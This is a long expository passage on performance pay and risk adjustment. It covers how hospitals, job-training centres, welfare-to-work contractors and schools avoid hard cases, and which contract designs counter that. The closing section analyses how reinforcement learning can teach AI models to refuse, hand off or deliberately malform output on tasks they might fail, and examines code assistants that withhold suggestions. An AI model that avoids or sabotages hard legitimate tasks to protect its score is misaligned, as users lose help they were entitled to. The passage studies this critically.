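Some risk-adjustment formulas deliberately leave out certain patient traits, and the most disputed omission is poverty. Suppose 24% of poor patients with heart failure return to hospital within a month, compared with 18% of other patients with the condition. Part of the gap may come from the poor patients' circumstances, such as being unable to afford medicines or having nobody at home to help. The rest may come from worse care at the hospitals that serve them.

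Suppose each cause accounts for half of the gap. A well-run hospital with only poor patients would then have 21 readmissions per hundred. If the formula doesn't adjust for poverty and predicts 18, this hospital seems to have three too many, which gives it a reason to avoid poor patients. If the formula adjusts for the whole gap and predicts 24, the hospital looks better than expected, but a badly run hospital with 24 readmissions looks average.

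Statisticians can partly separate the causes by comparing richer and poorer patients within the same hospital, where both groups have the same doctors and nurses. In this example, that comparison would give a gap of 3 points and a prediction of 21. The method fails if a hospital treats its poor patients worse than its other patients, because the model would then count bad care as an effect of poverty.

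As a rougher compromise, Medicare's readmissions programme has since October 2018 compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on Medicaid. This avoids comparing hospitals in poor areas with those in rich ones, but a hospital can now escape a penalty by matching its group, even if the whole group does badly. Adjusting for poverty is easier to defend for results that depend heavily on life at home, such as readmissions or exam scores, than for deaths on the operating table.

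Adjusting payments raises a further difficulty, because patients can cost less when they don't get the care they need. Brown and colleagues found that Hispanic people with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 less than their risk-adjusted payments. Medicare did not adjust for ethnicity or income, so insurers could profit by advertising to this group. The researchers suggest that a formula could account for combinations of demographic traits and diseases. That would remove the profit, but if these patients cost less because they have trouble seeing a specialist, it would also base payments for their care on the low spending that results.

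### What better data and models can repair

A model with more data can help adjust surgeons' results for risks that a registry misses. MLO's *Researchers show that a machine learning model can improve mortality risk prediction* (2023) describes a model that a team at Mount Sinai in New York built from the hospital's own electronic health records. The model predicted deaths after heart surgery better than the standard models based on national data. Some unusual operations have no standard risk score, so surgeons who do them get no credit for their difficulty. Ong and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to predict deaths from heart and chest operations of this kind.

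A model that used doctors' notes might account for David's difficulty crossing the room and so predict a risk closer to 12 percent. But surgeons would then have a new reason to write their notes with the score in mind. A caseload of 31 patients would also still be a small sample, and the model couldn't show whether poor patients do badly because of their circumstances or their care.

A model built from one hospital's records can also hide poor surgery there. If many past patients died because the surgeons were unskilled, the model predicts many deaths, and the surgeons appear to meet expectations. The model is useful for advising a patient about the risks of surgery at that hospital, but a fair comparison needs data from many hospitals.

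If a hospital uses a risk model like Mount Sinai's while the state still publishes results based on a simpler formula, the hospital can identify the patients whose risk the state overestimates. This makes selection easier than when surgeons relied on their own judgement. Insurers already had a similar advantage over Medicare in 2004. Earlier research that Brown and colleagues cite found that insurers could predict at least 20 to 25 percent of the variation in costs, about twice what Medicare's new formula explained.

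Updating the formula with newer data can make selection more profitable. Medicare estimates the formula from people in traditional Medicare. If the cheaper patients with a disease leave for private plans, those who remain cost more on average, and the next estimate raises the payment for that disease. CMS (2026) proposed replacing the formula's 2019 spending data with data from 2024, but Rajan (2026), in *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*, told insurers that the existing formula would remain in use for 2027.

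CMS (2025) has also worked on estimating the formula from private plans' records of care. This would avoid the bias from people leaving traditional Medicare, but MedPAC finds those records incomplete, and they contain the extra diagnoses that insurers added.

Brown and colleagues propose using patients' choices of coverage as a warning instead. If patients with a certain disease start moving from traditional Medicare to private plans, Medicare is probably paying the plans too much for at least some of them and could lower the payment. But a lower payment for everyone with the disease would give plans even more reason to avoid the costliest patients. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2026) likewise argues that reform needs a clear purpose as well as better prediction. A formula can predict costs more accurately on average and still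 leave an insurer with good reason to avoid a patient whose chemotherapy costs more than the payment.

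## Telling real improvement from a change in who is served

When a surgeon's published death rate falls, an evaluator can measure how much of the fall comes from better results and how much from a change in who has surgery.

### Splitting a change in a rate

An overall death rate is the average of the death rates in each group of patients, weighted by each group's share of all patients. If s is a group's share and r is its death rate, the overall rate is R = Σ sr.

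Suppose a group's share changes from s to s′ and its death rate from r to r′. Its contribution to the overall rate then changes by s′r′ − sr. Changing the death rate first and the share second splits this into s(r′ − r) + r′(s′ − s). Changing the share first gives s′(r′ − r) + r(s′ − s). The totals are equal, but the two orders credit different amounts to each cause, so the usual practice is to average them. Added up over all groups, the result is

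R′ − R = Σ ½(s + s′)(r′ − r) + Σ ½(r + r′)(s′ − s).

The first sum is the change due to different results within each group, and the second is the change due to a different mix of patients. Kitagawa introduced this kind of split in 1955 to compare death rates in populations of different ages, according to Paglino (2026) in *The groupwise decomposition*. Vaupel and Canudas Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove a version for averages that change continuously.

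Suppose a hospital loses 1 percent of its easy cases and 15 percent of its hard ones, and hard cases fall from 10 to 3 percent of the total:

| | Share of hard cases | Deaths in easy cases | Deaths in hard cases | Overall rate | Change from results | Change from mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 1% | 15% | 2.40% | | |
| After, with no gain in skill | 3% | 1% | 15% | 1.42% | 0 | −0.98 points |
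| After, with better care of hard cases | 3% | 1% | 12% | 1.33% | −0.195 points | −0.875 points |

In the second row, the death rate falls by 41 percent although nobody operates any better. In the third row, the hospital's care does improve, but that accounts for only 18 percent of the fall.

The accuracy of the split depends on how well the records group patients by risk. Suppose half of the hard cases have a 10 percent risk of death and half have a 20 percent risk, but the records do not distinguish them. If the hospital refuses all the patients with a 20 percent risk, the death rate among its hard cases falls from 15 to 10 percent, and the formula wrongly credits about two-fifths of the overall fall to better results. Relabelling patients can also create a false improvement. If staff start to record patients with a 5 percent risk as hard instead of easy, the death rate falls in both groups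 even though no patient's risk has changed.

### Methods that go further

One way around these problems is to measure outcomes for everyone who needed the service, whether or not they received it. The results then include any deaths among patients the hospital refused.

This method assumes that the agent cannot influence who belongs to the population. The assumption is reasonable for heart attacks, which is why Dranove and colleagues followed all older heart-attack patients. It is less reasonable for conditions such as back pain, which doctors diagnose more freely. The method also dilutes real effects. If one patient in eight has surgery, an improvement that saves 2 in every 100 surgical patients lowers the death rate of the whole population by 0.25 percentage points.

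A difference-in-differences comparison of places with and without a scheme assumes that both would otherwise have changed equally and that the scheme does not affect the comparison group. The second assumption is doubtful if, for instance, hospitals facing readmission penalties improved care for all their patients. And if the scheme leads surgeons to refuse hard cases, a comparison of surgical death rates will still make it look like a success. An evaluator therefore also has to count everyone who needed surgery.

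Sometimes chance decides who serves a patient or pupil. An ambulance service may take patients to whichever of two hospitals is on duty, and a school with too many applicants may draw lots for its places. Neither hospital has chosen the easier patients, so a difference in deaths that is too large to be luck suggests a difference in care. The evaluator has to count each patient under the hospital that was on duty, even if that hospital sent the patient elsewhere, and each lottery winner under the school that offered the place, even if the pupil left before the exam. Otherwise the hospital or school could still remove hard cases after they were assigned. The method fails if how ill patients are depends on which hospital is on duty, for example if one hospital is always on duty at weekends, when patients may be sicker. The evaluator also learns nothing from a school lottery about children whose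 families never applied.

If researchers randomly assign people to receive a service or not, the difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates the average gain from the service. It doesn't estimate the effect of paying for results. Estimating that requires assigning the payment scheme itself at random, as Medicare did when it chose areas for its transplant payment model.

### The job-training trial

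American job training has both a well-documented reward scheme and a large randomised trial. The Job Training Partnership Act programme began in 1982 and served about a million disadvantaged people a year through more than 600 local centres. The centres offered classroom training, subsidised work at private firms and help finding a job.

States rewarded centres mainly for the share of trainees who had jobs and for those trainees' wages, measured either when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. A successful centre could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget, according to Heckman and colleagues, but it could not pay the money to staff as bonuses.

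The Act had called for measures of the increase in employment and earnings. As Barnow and Smith (2004) explain in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, the Department of Labor measured their levels instead, because it wrongly believed that almost everyone was unemployed on joining and any later job would be an increase. Even if that had been true, some trainees would have found work without the programme.

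The trial took place at 16 centres in the late 1980s. Staff accepted applicants as usual, and researchers then randomly assigned them to a group that could use the programme or one that could not for the next 18 months. Surveys recorded work and earnings for everyone after about 18 months and for a random subsample after about 30 months. The organisers had tried to choose the centres at random, but too many refused, so they relied on volunteers.

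Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the trial to test whether the rewarded outcomes predicted the actual gains. A trial gives the average gain for a group but not for any one person, so they divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by traits such as age, schooling and recent work. For each group they estimated the gain from the programme and calculated the average score on four of the official measures. They scaled up the gains because about four in ten of the people offered the programme never enrolled.

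If the measures had worked, groups with better scores would have gained more from the programme. Among women, 15 of the 16 relationships between a score and a gain were negative. In groups where women's average hourly wage on leaving was a dollar higher, the programme added $578 less to their earnings over 18 months, a result just short of the usual standard of significance. Among men, 11 of the 16 relationships were positive, but only three were significant even at the looser 10 percent level. Measures taken 13 weeks after trainees left usually predicted gains no better than those taken on the day they left.

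No measure explained more than about 12 percent of the differences in gains between groups. This is weaker evidence against the measures than it seems, because the estimated gains contain a lot of chance variation that no measure could predict. But chance variation alone would not make a good measure point in the wrong direction so often.

Most other studies also find that better short-run outcomes don't reliably go with larger gains. Barnow and Smith describe an evaluation of the Job Corps, a federal programme for young people, in which centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running did not produce systematically larger gains than those in the bottom third. The main exception is a study of a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, where better short-run outcomes did go with larger gains. Everyone in that programme received similar training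 for the same occupation, whereas in a broader programme a trainee who goes on to further study may look like a failure after 13 weeks but earn more later.

### Why creaming cost little

Heckman and colleagues also asked whether trainees with better prospects gained more or less than others. To find out, they assumed that the programme did not change how people ranked by earnings, so the person in the middle with training would also have been in the middle without it. They could then compare the trial's two groups at each rank.

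Among women, the lowest fifth earned nothing over the 18 months with or without the programme. The gain was roughly constant, at about $800, from the 20th to the 90th percentile, and larger in the top tenth. For men, the gain was also fairly constant over much of the range, though this is less certain.

Comparisons by recorded traits gave mixed results. Women on welfare, who had poorer job prospects, gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women had no detectable gain. Men who already had a job when they applied gained more over 18 months than men who did not, but that difference was no longer statistically clear after 30 months. Heckman and colleagues conclude that creaming caused at most a modest loss or gain in efficiency, and acknowledge that the evidence is noisy.

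A reward scheme can point centres towards the wrong people without doing much harm. Suppose a centre has 100 places and 200 applicants, half with an 80 percent chance of a job after the course and half with a 45 percent chance. If the course adds $800 to everyone's earnings, the centre adds $80,000 whichever half it admits. Because gains don't vary with prospects here, the job rate is useless as a guide to gains, and creaming doesn't reduce the total gain. Creaming did more harm in the example of Anna and Ben, because the person with worse prospects had much more to gain.

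The trial could not detect every cost of creaming, because it included only people whom a centre had already accepted. At Corpus Christi, Texas, that was about a third of applicants. Heckman and colleagues give an example with four equally common kinds of applicant and room for half of them:

| Kind of applicant | Gain from training | Score on the official measure |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, takes the first job | 100 | 50 |
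| Large gain, searches longer | 120 | 20 |
| Smaller gain, takes the first job | 50 | 50 |
| Smaller gain, searches longer | 80 | 10 |

A centre that wanted the largest gains would admit the first two kinds, for an average gain of 110. If it wanted the best score instead, it would admit the two kinds who take the first job, and the average gain would be only 75. Everyone admitted this way would score 50, so an evaluator who saw only the trainees would find no link between score and gain and would miss the loss.

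The analysis also does not measure whether rewards made staff work harder. If the rewards had raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the relationship between scores and gains would have been the same.

### What efficiency leaves out

If people with good and bad prospects gain equally, there is no efficiency reason to prefer either group. The Act directed centres to serve those who could benefit and were "most in need", and Heckman and colleagues argue that objections to creaming must therefore rest on fairness. Their findings also suggest that putting the neediest first would sacrifice little total gain, which weakens the main argument against doing so. This would not hold if centres served only the women in the lowest fifth, who gained no earnings on these estimates.

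Adding up dollars also treats $800 as equally valuable to everyone, although it matters more to a person who earns $3,000 a year than to one who earns $15,000.

### Whether the centres creamed

Cragg (1995), in *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting*, looked for creaming by comparing states with stronger and weaker incentives. A national survey of young people recorded their past work experience, which the official adjustment of targets left out. Cragg's estimates imply that where unemployment was low and incentives were weak, people who had worked a tenth of the time since leaving school were 2.8 times as likely to enrol as those who had worked six-tenths of it. Where incentives were strong, they were 2.3 times as likely. Less experienced people still enrolled more often, but by a smaller margin. Where unemployment was high, the strength of the incentive made no difference.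 (These figures are for states that made no special allowances for centres in difficulty.)

Cragg also found that experienced trainees' earnings rose less, which would make creaming inefficient. But the rise is the difference between earnings before and after training, and people often enrol just after losing a job. If someone who normally earns $12,000 earns $6,000 in a bad year, takes a useless course and then returns to $12,000, the course would seem to have raised their earnings by $6,000. Among trainees with equal experience, earnings grew faster where incentives were stronger, which could outweigh the harm from creaming, but that result was not statistically significant.

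A simpler approach is to compare trainees with everyone who was eligible. Barnow and Smith cite a Tennessee study in which 70.7 percent of trainees found jobs. The study estimated that 61.6 percent would have found jobs if eligible people had joined at random. The 9-point gap comes from differences in who joined, but the centres did not necessarily cause those differences, since people also decide for themselves whether to apply.

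Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, divided entry into stages. A person had to be eligible, know about the programme, apply and be accepted, and then enrol. Many differences between groups arose before staff had much influence. People who had left school early, for instance, were less likely to have heard of the programme. At the later stages, Heckman and Smith found only modest evidence of cream skimming. At Corpus Christi, the only centre in the trial with good records of its applicants, staff even tended to favour people with poor earnings prospects.

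Creaming may have worsened after 2000, when a new programme replaced this one and dropped the statistical adjustment for trainees' characteristics. Barnow and Smith quote a government review of several Midwestern states, where registrations had fallen to half their previous level. Local offices seemed reluctant to register people who might lower their results, although the difficulties of starting a new programme may have caused some of the fall.

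### The data an evaluator needs

The most important record is the one that most of these centres lacked, a list of the cases they declined. An evaluator needs:

- every case that the agent declined or discouraged, with the date and the reason, as the American matching system keeps for kidney offers;
- the difficulty of each case as it appeared before the decision, recorded under definitions that stay the same when the scheme begins;
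- what later happened to the people turned away, from a source such as death or tax records that the agent does not control;
- outcomes measured late enough to include slow benefits, such as those of further study;
- the same information for earlier years and for places without the scheme.

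## Contracts and rules that make hard cases worth taking

A principal who finds that agents avoid hard cases can pay more for those cases, judge agents on different measures, forbid refusals, or make pay depend less on results. Governments have tried all four, and much of the evidence comes from programmes that help unemployed people find work.

### Higher prices for hard groups

A provider that spends £1,000 on each person must be paid £5,000 per job to break even if one person in five finds work, and £20,000 if one in twenty does. A government can therefore make a group with poor prospects worth serving by paying more for each success in that group.

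Britain's Work Programme offered contractors more for helping people in harder-to-place groups into work. It took on long-term unemployed people from June 2011 to March 2017, according to the Department for Work and Pensions, which ran it. The department paid contractors a small fee for each participant, a larger sum once the participant had worked for three or six months, and more for each further four weeks in work. It set prices for nine groups, defined by the benefit each person received. *Support for All in the UK Work Programme* (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014) puts the most a contractor could earn at £3,810 for a young jobseeker and £13,720 for some people on Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people with an illness or disability.

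Contractors still planned to spend less on the people who could earn them higher payments. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reports that in 20 contracts, contractors had cut planned spending on each new disability benefit claimant from £1,360 when they bid to £630. They planned to spend £870 on each person in the largest group of ordinary jobseekers. Among new disability claimants who had finished the programme, 11 percent had worked long enough to earn the contractor its main payment. The department had expected 22 percent, and the auditors put the rate in earlier programmes at about 12 percent.

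The department's overoptimistic forecast probably contributed to the cuts. At £1,360 per person, each successful case costs about £6,200 if 22 percent of people succeed, but £12,400 if 11 percent do. Contractors also told the auditors that group sessions and less frequent contact suited some of the later participants, who were less ready for work.

Staff at the providers described parking more openly. One told Rees and colleagues that some contractors rated people green, amber or red on the first day. Advisers saw green clients once or twice a week and amber clients at least once a fortnight, while a red client might get a phone call once a month. Newton, one of the official evaluators, wrote in *The Work Programme* that it was hard to avoid the conclusion that creaming and parking were happening, but noted that some harder-to-help people had longer and more thorough meetings. Rees and colleagues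 also found that disabled participants had lower success rates in all 40 contracts. This is weaker evidence, because it could arise even if every contractor gave everyone equal help.

Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, found that the nine payment groups were a poor guide to difficulty. They took 528 people from a national household survey who would have belonged to one of four main groups, and followed them for about a year. Eighteen percent moved into lasting work, but a person's payment group was almost no help in predicting who would. A statistical model based on personal characteristics predicted this much better. About 37 percent of the tenth rated most employable found lasting work, compared with under 2 percent of the tenth rated least employable. At a single price of £5,000 per job, a contractor could expect £1,850 for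 each person in the top tenth and less than £100 for each person in the bottom tenth.

Carter and Whitworth tested the model on the same people they had used to build it, so it would probably do less well with new participants. They propose replacing the benefit groups with groups based on predicted chances of work, as Australia has done. Australia's system has also had problems with parking and with people being put in the wrong group. An adviser who meets a client, like a surgeon who meets a patient, will also learn things that no formula includes.

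Carter and Whitworth also list a price that rises with the number of successes, which doesn't require classifying participants. For every hundred participants, a contractor might earn £2,000 for each of the first 20 who find work and £8,000 for each one after that. The easiest participants to help tend to find work first, so the higher price applies mostly to harder cases. But it gives no incentive to a contractor who expects only 15 successes.

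Despite parking, the Work Programme increased employment among jobseekers over 25 and was worth its cost, according to a later evaluation summarised in the Cabinet Office's *The work programme*. The evaluation also found that some groups benefited less than others.

### A fixed fee and a smaller bonus

Paying part of the price in advance makes hard cases less risky, but it also weakens the reward for good work. Suppose it costs €2,000 to serve a client, and a government is choosing between two contracts:

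| | €6,000 per job | €1,500 per client plus €3,000 per job |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay for a client with a 50% chance | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Lowest chance at which the firm breaks even | 33% | 17% |
| Reward for raising a client's chance by one percentage point | €60 | €30 |

The second contract makes many more clients worth accepting. But if an extra hour of help costs the firm €40 and raises a client's chance of success by one percentage point, only the first contract makes that hour worth giving. This trade-off between effort and selection arises because a larger bonus encourages the agent both to work harder and to choose cases more carefully. A firm on the second contract could also collect the €1,500 and do nothing, so the government needs to check that clients receive a service.

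Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied a similar choice in the Netherlands. Between 2002 and 2005 the Dutch benefits administration assigned about 244,000 unemployed and disabled people to private firms. At first, contracts typically paid half the price as a fixed amount and half when the client found a job. The administration then moved some kinds of client, mostly those with good prospects, to contracts that paid nothing unless the client found a job. Firms could send clients back, but those that returned many risked losing future contracts.

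Koning and Heinrich compared changes among the clients whose contracts switched with changes among the rest. They estimated these effects of paying only for jobs, in percentage points:

| | Unemployed clients | Disabled clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clients whom the firm sent back | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Other clients who never started | −0.1 | +5.5 |
| Clients who found a job | +2.8 | +1.2 (could be chance) |
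| Jobs with contracts of 6–12 months | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Jobs with longer contracts | +0.5 (could be chance) | −2.1 (weak evidence) |

Full outcome pay modestly increased the number of unemployed clients who found work, with no sign that firms became more selective about whom they served. Among disabled clients, more people never entered the programme, and the share who found work did not clearly increase. Some of those who never started may have found a job on their own, while others may have given up because the firm discouraged them.

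Disabled clients who found work also found it almost a fifth faster under full outcome pay. Koning and Heinrich take this as a sign that firms concentrated on the most employable clients and gave the others little help. The evidence is indirect, because average search times would also fall if the slowest clients had never started.

These results suggest using full outcome pay for clients with good prospects and a larger fixed fee for the rest. The Work Programme instead relied more on outcome pay than the programme before it, including for disabled people. Rees and colleagues estimate that only about 10 percent of its potential payments came at the start, compared with 40 percent in the earlier programme.

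### Sharing the cost of extreme cases

The same compromise can work when the agent's risk is that a case will be expensive. Medicare pays a hospital a lump sum per admission, but for exceptionally expensive patients it adds 80 percent of the cost above a set limit. If the lump sum is $10,000, the limit is $15,000 and a patient costs $25,000, the extra payment is $8,000. This cuts the hospital's loss from $15,000 to $7,000, so it has less reason to refuse the patient. It also has less reason to avoid waste, because above the limit it keeps only 20 cents of each dollar it cuts from its costs. Newhouse favoured mixed payment for health insurers because of this conflict between efficiency and selection.

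Cost sharing can go wrong when the agent influences the recorded cost. Medicare estimated costs partly from hospitals' list prices, and the US government accused Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain, of inflating its prices to collect more of these extra payments. In 2006 Tenet agreed to pay $900 million to settle that and other claims.

### Paying for rank among similar cases

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, designed a bonus for teachers that gives them no reason to favour pupils near a pass mark. It works in four steps:

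1. Group each pupil with pupils in other classes who started the year at the same level.
2. Test everyone at the end of the year and rank each pupil within that group.
3. Add up the percentile ranks of all the pupils in a teacher's class.
4. Pay the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total.

A pupil who does better than 70 percent of similar pupils adds 0.70 to the teacher's total, whether that pupil started near the bottom or near the top. As with growth measures for schools, a weak pupil does not automatically lower the teacher's result.

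Each ranking amounts to a series of contests between teachers. Suppose two pupils start level and their teachers give them e₁ and e₂ units of help. The first pupil finishes ahead with probability H(e₁ − e₂), where H describes how luck differs between the two. When both teachers give the same help, a little more from the first raises the chance of winning at the rate h(0), the slope of H at zero. If a unit of help is worth R to society, a prize of R/h(0) makes the teacher's expected reward for it

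R/h(0) × h(0) = R.

The teacher therefore gains exactly what society gains. The pupil's starting level no longer appears in the formula because the opponent started at the same level. The scheme also uses only ranks, so the authority can set a completely different test each year, which makes it harder to coach pupils for particular questions.

The proof assumes that luck is distributed the same way for every pupil and that teachers do not privately know how they compare with their rivals. A pupil with trouble at home can still lower the bonus, as under a growth measure. Barlevy and Neal also accept that their scheme does nothing about cheating or skills that tests do not measure. Because efficient effort is not always equal, the scheme directs more help to pupils who learn more from each hour of it.

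Schools in Uganda often encourage weak pupils to leave before the primary leaving exam, because poor results bring unwelcome attention. In *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2018) tested whether percentile pay, which gives teachers a reason to help every pupil, would keep those pupils in school. Attendance two school years later rose from 56 to 60 percent overall, and from 57 to 64 percent in schools that had maths textbooks. In the schools with books, maths scores also rose among pupils who could already use a grade-six text. Teachers in schools without books reported the same increase in effort, but some lacked the means to help every pupil, and Gilligan and colleagues found little benefit there.

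In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 216 primary schools in western China to a control group or one of three bonus schemes for maths teachers. One scheme, percentile pay, raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, with similar gains for weak, middling and strong pupils in a class. Bonuses based on the class's average score or average improvement had no significant effect. Percentile pay had a clear effect only when the top prize was two months' salary instead of one.

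In Tanzania, a simpler scheme that paid teachers according to the pass marks their pupils reached did at least as well as percentile pay. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) tested each scheme in 60 schools and compared them with 60 schools where teachers got no bonus. The pass marks ranged from recognising numbers to multiplying them, so most pupils had a mark within reach. Teachers earned more for skills that fewer pupils mastered.

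After two years, scores on the test that decided the bonuses were 0.22 standard deviations higher with several pass marks and 0.13 higher with percentile pay. On a separate test with nothing at stake, the gains were 0.10 and 0.04, and the 0.04 gain could be due to chance. Mbiti and colleagues think pupils tried harder on the test that decided the bonuses.

In the first year, the best pupils gained most from percentile pay. By the second year, both percentile pay and the scheme with several pass marks produced gains across all five bands of starting scores, though the estimates for each band are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences. More pupils took the test that decided the bonuses in schools with bonuses than in schools without them, so teachers do not seem to have kept weak pupils from taking it. The scheme with several pass marks was also cheaper to run.

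The results from China and Tanzania are compatible because the simpler schemes differed. China's used the class average, which gives a teacher little idea of how to help a particular child, while Tanzania's used a list of skills, which gives clearer guidance. On this evidence, a designer can reduce the neglect of weak pupils either by ranking similar pupils against each other or by giving every pupil a target within reach.

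### Counting everyone, served or not

A principal can also judge a provider on everyone who was eligible for help. The first social impact bond, which began at Peterborough prison in England in 2010, did this. Investors provided about £5 million to support men leaving prison after sentences of less than a year, and the government would repay the investors only if reconvictions fell far enough. The measure included all such men released from the prison, even those who never used the service. Staff could not improve the result by turning away a man who was likely to reoffend, because his convictions counted anyway. The transplant network's offer-acceptance measure applies the same principle by counting refused offers.

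Evaluators compared the men with similar men released from other prisons, so investors were paid for reducing reconvictions relative to that group, not simply for a low reconviction rate. They also counted every reconviction in the year after release. If they had recorded only whether a man was reconvicted, investors would have earned nothing from continuing to help a man convicted in his first month, however many later offences the service prevented.

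Darrick Jolliffe and Carol Hedderman reported in 2014 that the first group of about 1,000 men had 142 reconvictions per hundred men, compared with 155 in the comparison group. This 8.4 percent reduction fell short of the 10 percent that would have triggered an early payment. The reduction was 9.7 percent for the second group and 9.0 percent for the two groups combined, which passed the overall target of 7.5 percent. Investors got their money back with a return of about 3 percent a year. The government dropped a planned third group when it introduced supervision for short-sentence prisoners nationwide.

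Unrecorded differences between Peterborough's prisoners and the prisoners they were compared with could explain part of the result. A provider paid in this way could still neglect men it thought it could not influence, since their convictions would count whatever it did. This is less harmful than ordinary creaming, because the provider neglects the men it expects to help least. But it may be wrong about them, or may give up on men who need expensive help.

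### Duties to accept

The most direct remedy is to stop agents from choosing their clients. The Work Programme randomly assigned people to the contractors in each area, which prevented contractors from refusing the hardest clients but not from parking them, or giving them little help. Koning and Heinrich suggest that contractors may park clients instead when the rules prevent them from refusing them.

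Under the cab-rank rule, a barrister in England and Wales who is free and competent to take a case must accept it for a proper fee, however unpopular the client. The rule is named after the taxi queue, where the first driver must take the next passenger. John Flood and Morten Hviid argued in a 2013 report for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators, that the rule had many exceptions and that nobody seemed to enforce it. A barrister's clerk can avoid a case by saying that the diary is full or by quoting a very high fee. The profession's representatives replied that the rule shapes how barristers behave and protects those who defend hated clients. The lack of disciplinary cases could mean that barristers obey the rule or that evasion is hard to prove.

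The cab-rank rule does not require barristers to work for a fee that depends on winning, so they can still screen cases offered on those terms, as American contingency-fee lawyers do.

Since 1986, American law has placed a similar duty on hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department. They must examine everyone who comes to the emergency department, and must stabilise an emergency or arrange a proper transfer, whether or not the patient can pay. Shortly before the law was passed, Robert Schiff and colleagues studied 467 patients whom other hospitals had transferred to Cook County Hospital in Chicago. Lack of adequate insurance was the reason for 87 percent of the transfers, and 24 percent of the patients arrived unstable.

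Hospitals still sometimes break the law. Sophie Terp and colleagues found that federal inspectors cited 27 percent of hospitals for violations at least once between 2005 and 2014. That was only 1.7 citations per million emergency visits, but many patients probably do not know they can complain. Some avoidance may also be legal. In a 2019 study of emergency visits for lung conditions, Arjun Venkatesh and colleagues found that the odds of a transfer were about 2.4 times as high for uninsured patients as for privately insured patients, even though the first hospital had an intensive care unit.

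The duty also ends when the patient is stable. A hospital must treat a heart attack, but its surgeon can decline a risky bypass the following week.

### Reporting results privately

Confidential reports give surgeons less reason to refuse risky patients and may also improve care. From 1990, all the heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont received confidential figures on their results, trained in how to improve care and visited one another's hospitals. Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1996 that deaths after bypass surgery then fell to 24 percent below the number expected.

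The confidential figures may not have caused the decline. William Ghali and colleagues found a similar decline over the same period in Massachusetts, which had neither a confidential programme of this kind nor public reports. Private reporting also doesn't help patients choose a surgeon, and it relies on surgeons wanting to improve, though Kolstad's study of Pennsylvania suggests that many do.

### Matching the design to the problem

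Some of these designs need to work together. A duty to accept hard cases prevents dumping but gives the agent no reason to treat those cases well. A higher price for them can provide that reason. The Work Programme combined the two, but its prices were too crude to have this effect.

| Design | Avoidance it addresses | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices for hard groups | Creaming and parking between groups | Creaming and parking within each group |
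| Fixed fee plus a smaller bonus | Refusal of people with a low chance of success | Less effort for everyone |
| Sharing the cost of extreme cases | Dumping and skimping of the costliest patients | Waste and inflated costs |
| Pay for rank among similar cases | Neglect of people far from a pass mark | Unrecorded difficulty and unmeasured skills |
| Results for everyone eligible | Dumping and removal from the denominator | Neglect of people who seem hard to influence |
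| Random assignment or a duty to accept | Dumping | Parking, excuses and weak enforcement |
| Private reports | Refusals to protect a public reputation | Little pressure on agents who do not care about their results |

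## AI systems that can decline tasks or users

Training can teach an AI model to avoid hard cases, even though the model has no income or reputation to protect. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores each result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score influences the model's behaviour as pay or a published ranking influences a surgeon's.

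Instead of attempting a task, a model can usually refuse, ask a question, hand the task to a person, or produce something so malformed that the scoring program rejects it. Suppose a developer scores a success as +1, a failure as −1 and everything else as 0. The formula for a training centre choosing its trainees then gives an acceptance threshold of 50 percent, so training will tend to push the model towards attempting only the tasks it is more likely than not to complete successfully.

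### Code suggestions that a model holds back

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a worked example of such a threshold. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

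0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on the suggestion's size, among other things.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 for the same requests, and programmers would accept about 303 (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. On these figures the selection may well be benign, because programmers get as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions. The Cursor engineers also point out that the model should show nothing when nobody could know what the programmer will do next.

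The totals could still hide a loss, because the number of accepted suggestions would look the same if the new model withheld long, difficult suggestions and made more short, easy ones.

Holding back more suggestions can deprive programmers of some they would have accepted. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used records of 535 Microsoft programmers who worked with GitHub Copilot, a similar assistant. They trained a second model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, then calculated the effect of hiding the least promising ones. The model could have hidden 52.9 percent of suggestions. Programmers would have rejected 91.3 percent of those and accepted the other 8.7 percent.

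Mozannar and colleagues calculate that hiding 53 percent of suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5 to 45.6 percent, though they expect this is an overestimate. Their own figures imply about 38 percent. Programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The 53 hidden ones would have included 4.6 of these, leaving 17.9 acceptances among the 47 still shown. The acceptance rate would have been much higher, but programmers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted.

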